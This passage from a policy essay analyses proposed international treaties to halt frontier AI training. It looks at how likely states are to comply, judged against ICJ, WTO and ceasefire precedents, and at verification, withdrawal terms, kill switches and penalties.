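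In September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore a new institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Under this proposal, the institution could call a meeting but not order a halt. No permanent member of the Security Council signed the text. That month, President Trump instead had technology executives sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

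### What the proposals say about disobedience

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less computation than some leading models had already used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If monitoring then revealed worrying behaviour, a technical body could order a pause.

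A council, initially the United States and China, would supervise the technical body, and each member could veto its decisions. The United States could therefore block a pause order against an American company, much as it vetoed the resolutions on Nicaragua. But a veto would do less damage here than in the Security Council, where the disputed conduct continues during a deadlock. Under the draft treaty, the largest training runs are illegal without any order, and a smaller one cannot start while it is in dispute.

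The draft is weaker on what happens after a violation. The council decides by consensus, apparently including on whether one of its members broke the treaty. It also appoints the head of the technical body by consensus, so either country could keep that post empty, as the United States has done with the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft also allows "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Any party could take them on credible evidence without the council's prior approval, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

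Scher and colleagues treat force as a last resort but consider the threat of it essential to deterrence. They justify using force by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which covers a response to an armed attack. A training run is not an armed attack, so the legal basis is doubtful, especially against states that never joined the AI treaty. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could also start a war.

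*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder system, in which developers of models above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would run the system and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how such a treaty should end, and assumes that its members cannot physically stop each other from training. In that case, a great power's main reason to comply is that cheating would damage its reputation. Finke adds that reputation matters most if states still gain from trading with each other, which may not hold once only some have advanced AI. The court record gives another reason to doubt that reputation would deter cheating, since China's trade grew after it rejected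 the South China Sea award.

These proposals take their models mostly from arms control and environmental treaties. Scher and colleagues rely on agreements about nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and warships, and mention that members of the chemical weapons treaty can take disputes to the ICJ. Finke compares the exit terms of treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement. Scholefield and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN climate convention. Arms control is a sensible source for rules on inspection, but the record of courts is better evidence of what states do after a formal decision goes against them.

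### Closer to a ceasefire order than a boundary judgment

| | AI halt order | Interim order to stop a military operation | Boundary judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | Days to months | Days | Usually years |
| Conduct required | Stop, and keep not doing it | Stop, and keep not doing it | Withdraw once, then stay out |
| Strategic stakes | Very high for the leading states | Very high | Mostly modest |
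| Visibility of a breach | Large sites are visible, but their use is not | High | High on land, lower at sea |
| Reversibility of the harm | Possibly none | None for the dead | Mostly reversible |
| Who has to stop | Mostly private companies | Armed forces | Soldiers and officials |
| Prior consent | None yet | Often disputed | Often given jointly |

An order to halt AI training resembles an interim order in most respects, which makes compliance less likely. Russia ignored the order to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and most other governments at war have also ignored such orders. Boundary judgments have an excellent compliance record, but a government can hand over a swamp or a desert without fearing that a rival will overtake it in the next few months, as it might if it stopped training AI.

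The clearest rulings ordering a permanent member to give up something of military importance were against France in 1973, the United States in 1986, China in 2016 and Russia in 2022. None was enough to make the state stop. If major powers obeyed half of all such rulings, four refusals in a row would happen about 6% of the time. If they obeyed a quarter, it would happen about 32% of the time. So the record makes routine obedience unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional obedience. These cases are famous partly because the states refused, so they may make the odds of obedience look worse than they are.

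A halt order would be harder to carry out than a ceasefire because a government can command its army, but private AI companies can challenge the order in court and have shareholders and customers to satisfy. In the Avena case, President Bush wanted to comply but could not make Texas do so. A president who accepted a halt order would need a law that binds companies, and politically powerful industries have delayed compliance with many WTO rulings.

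The AI industry is unusual in that some of its leaders have asked for restraint. American steelmakers, for example, never lobbied for a ruling against zeroing. The heads of major AI firms appealed to the UN in September to regulate their technology, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had already called for companies to coordinate a slowdown, with public support from Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) reports. But the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times. A company that supports a joint slowdown may also still fight an order that applies only to itself.

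### When both sides fear the same thing

An invading army mostly endangers the other country, but a dangerous AI system could also harm the country that built it. A government might therefore want to halt training, even though it would never want to lose a war. That depends on how large it thinks the danger is and what its rival does.

Suppose two states are equally advanced. If only one keeps training, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, which has a probability of 20% if one state trains and 25% if both do. The table shows the expected result for one of the states.

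| | Rival halts | Rival trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It halts | 0 | −10 − 20 = −30 |
| It trains | 10 − 20 = −10 | −25 |

A state does better to halt if its rival halts (0 against −10) and to train if its rival trains (−25 against −30). Both states prefer a joint halt to any other outcome, but each will keep training if it expects the other to cheat. A halt order could help in the way Ginsburg and McAdams describe, by giving each state a reason to expect the other to halt, as long as each can see that the other has stopped.

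Now suppose both governments put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if one trains and 6% if both do. A state that trains alone expects to gain 5, and each state does better by training whatever its rival does. An order would change that only if it carried a penalty. With these numbers, a state wants to halt alongside its rival only if it thinks its own training carries more than a 10% risk of catastrophe.

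The numbers are invented, but they show why the government's own estimate of the risk matters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. The real rivals aren't equal either. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China might object to a halt that preserved this lead, and the United States might object to one that let China catch up.

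### Consent in advance

If states accepted a body's authority before any dispute, they could not credibly deny it later. When Russia, China and the United States refused to take part in cases, they all argued that the court or tribunal had no authority to hear them. WTO members accept dispute settlement when they join, and a similar rule for an AI body would avoid months of argument over jurisdiction.

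But governments that consent can also leave, as France and the United States left parts of the ICJ's jurisdiction after being sued.

Proposals differ on how easy it should be to leave an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Finke recommends four months, because a new competitor outside the treaty could build a large data centre in about that time and members would need to respond. Finke also warns that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat.

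Four months' notice is probably too short if members are a bigger worry than outsiders, since a government could give notice, prepare its data centres and start training the day its withdrawal took effect. A year's notice with the chips disabled is much safer, but a state determined to leave would have little reason to disable them. The duty to disable them would work best if inspectors already controlled the chips when the state gave notice.

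### Halting together

Orders that bind both sides have some encouraging precedents, such as the ICJ's order to Burkina Faso and Mali and the law of the sea tribunal's order to India and Italy in the Enrica Lexie case. A leader can defend a halt at home much more easily when the other side must halt too.

But a joint order can also fail when each state accuses the other of violating it, as happened with the 1996 order to Cameroon and Nigeria. In an AI halt, one false accusation could lead both states to resume training.

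Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let either one permanently shut off the other's chip clusters, so that neither would have to rely on trust. This would be a far stronger means of enforcement than anything behind an ICJ order. It would also let a hostile government, or a hacker who stole its codes, switch off computers that a rival's economy depends on. A switch that only paused training would be less frightening, and governments might be more willing to accept it.

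### Checking, and publishing what inspectors find

UN observers helped Libya and Chad by confirming a withdrawal that both had agreed to. An AI halt would need similar monitoring, but chips are much easier to hide than an army in the desert.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, seven of which rely on inspectors at data centres. They argue that inspectors could control known facilities, if necessary by cutting the power, and that finding hidden ones is the hardest part. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues want to monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, so satellites would have to find sites about 600 times smaller than those they reliably detect.

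Using public sources, the research group Epoch AI has located facilities that house just 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 78% of the chips to an owner. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

The problem would get worse over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. The researchers therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods, a restriction that would be even harder to verify.

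*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more sceptical, and concludes that international proposals depend on technical tools, such as meters built into chips, that are not yet good enough. This is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's confidence about known facilities, because inspectors need such tools to tell forbidden training from permitted use, but not to see that a building has no power. A complete shutdown would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on training, but it would stop the AI services that people already use.

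Inspectors' findings should be public where possible, because the ICJ's experience suggests that a government's own report is weak evidence that it has stopped the prohibited activity. But publication could reveal company secrets and the location of sensitive sites, so a workable rule might be to publish the inspectors' conclusion and share the technical evidence only with member governments.

### Penalties that don't need a vote

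An AI treaty could copy the WTO rule that makes permission to retaliate almost automatic. Once inspectors certified a violation, the other members would stop selling chips to the violator unless they all agreed to continue. The accused state could not block the penalty, although it apparently could under Scher and colleagues' draft.

Another version would restrict trade from the start. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whether countries meet AI safety standards. To keep its certificate, a country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This would give governments a commercial reason to join, though the scheme needs most of the large markets to take part.

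The WTO's experience suggests that such penalties would work better against small economies than against the United States or China. States might also treat a fixed penalty as the price of continuing to train, and payment is no substitute for compliance if the harm is irreversible. Chip restrictions partly avoid this problem because they make further training harder, but they would do little against a country that makes its own chips or has already stockpiled enough.

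Automatic penalties might push a powerful state to attack the system that imposes them, as the United States did by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. An AI treaty could guard against blocked appointments by keeping inspectors in office until governments agree on replacements, but it couldn't stop a major power from refusing to let inspectors in.

### A finding that national law turns into a halt

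An international panel could also issue a non-binding finding that a type of training had become too dangerous. Each member state would already have passed a law requiring its regulator to suspend such training after such a finding. The duty to halt would then come from national law, and a company that ignored it would face its own country's courts.

States have done something similar by agreeing to treat some of the ICJ's advisory opinions as decisive. The case of Israel's wall suggests that a government may obey its own courts more readily than the ICJ. Governments might also find this design easier to accept because no foreign body would give them orders. The institution that leaders proposed in September could make such findings without much change to its role.

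The finding would have to rest on tests that are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British AI safety institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to design tests that would clearly persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial of whether AI helps non-experts make biological weapons. A government would find such a result hard to dismiss, but the trial would take time and would not cover dangers that nobody had thought to test.

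This design also depends on legislatures. Congress passed laws to carry out the chemical weapons treaty and the agreement on ozone-depleting chemicals, so it can bind companies in this way. But it left most of the WTO losses that needed its vote unresolved for years. Requiring the law before the treaty takes effect would therefore be safer than relying on Congress to act after the panel has found a danger. Congress could still repeal the law, and it would be under the most pressure to do so if American companies had stopped training and Chinese ones appeared to be continuing.
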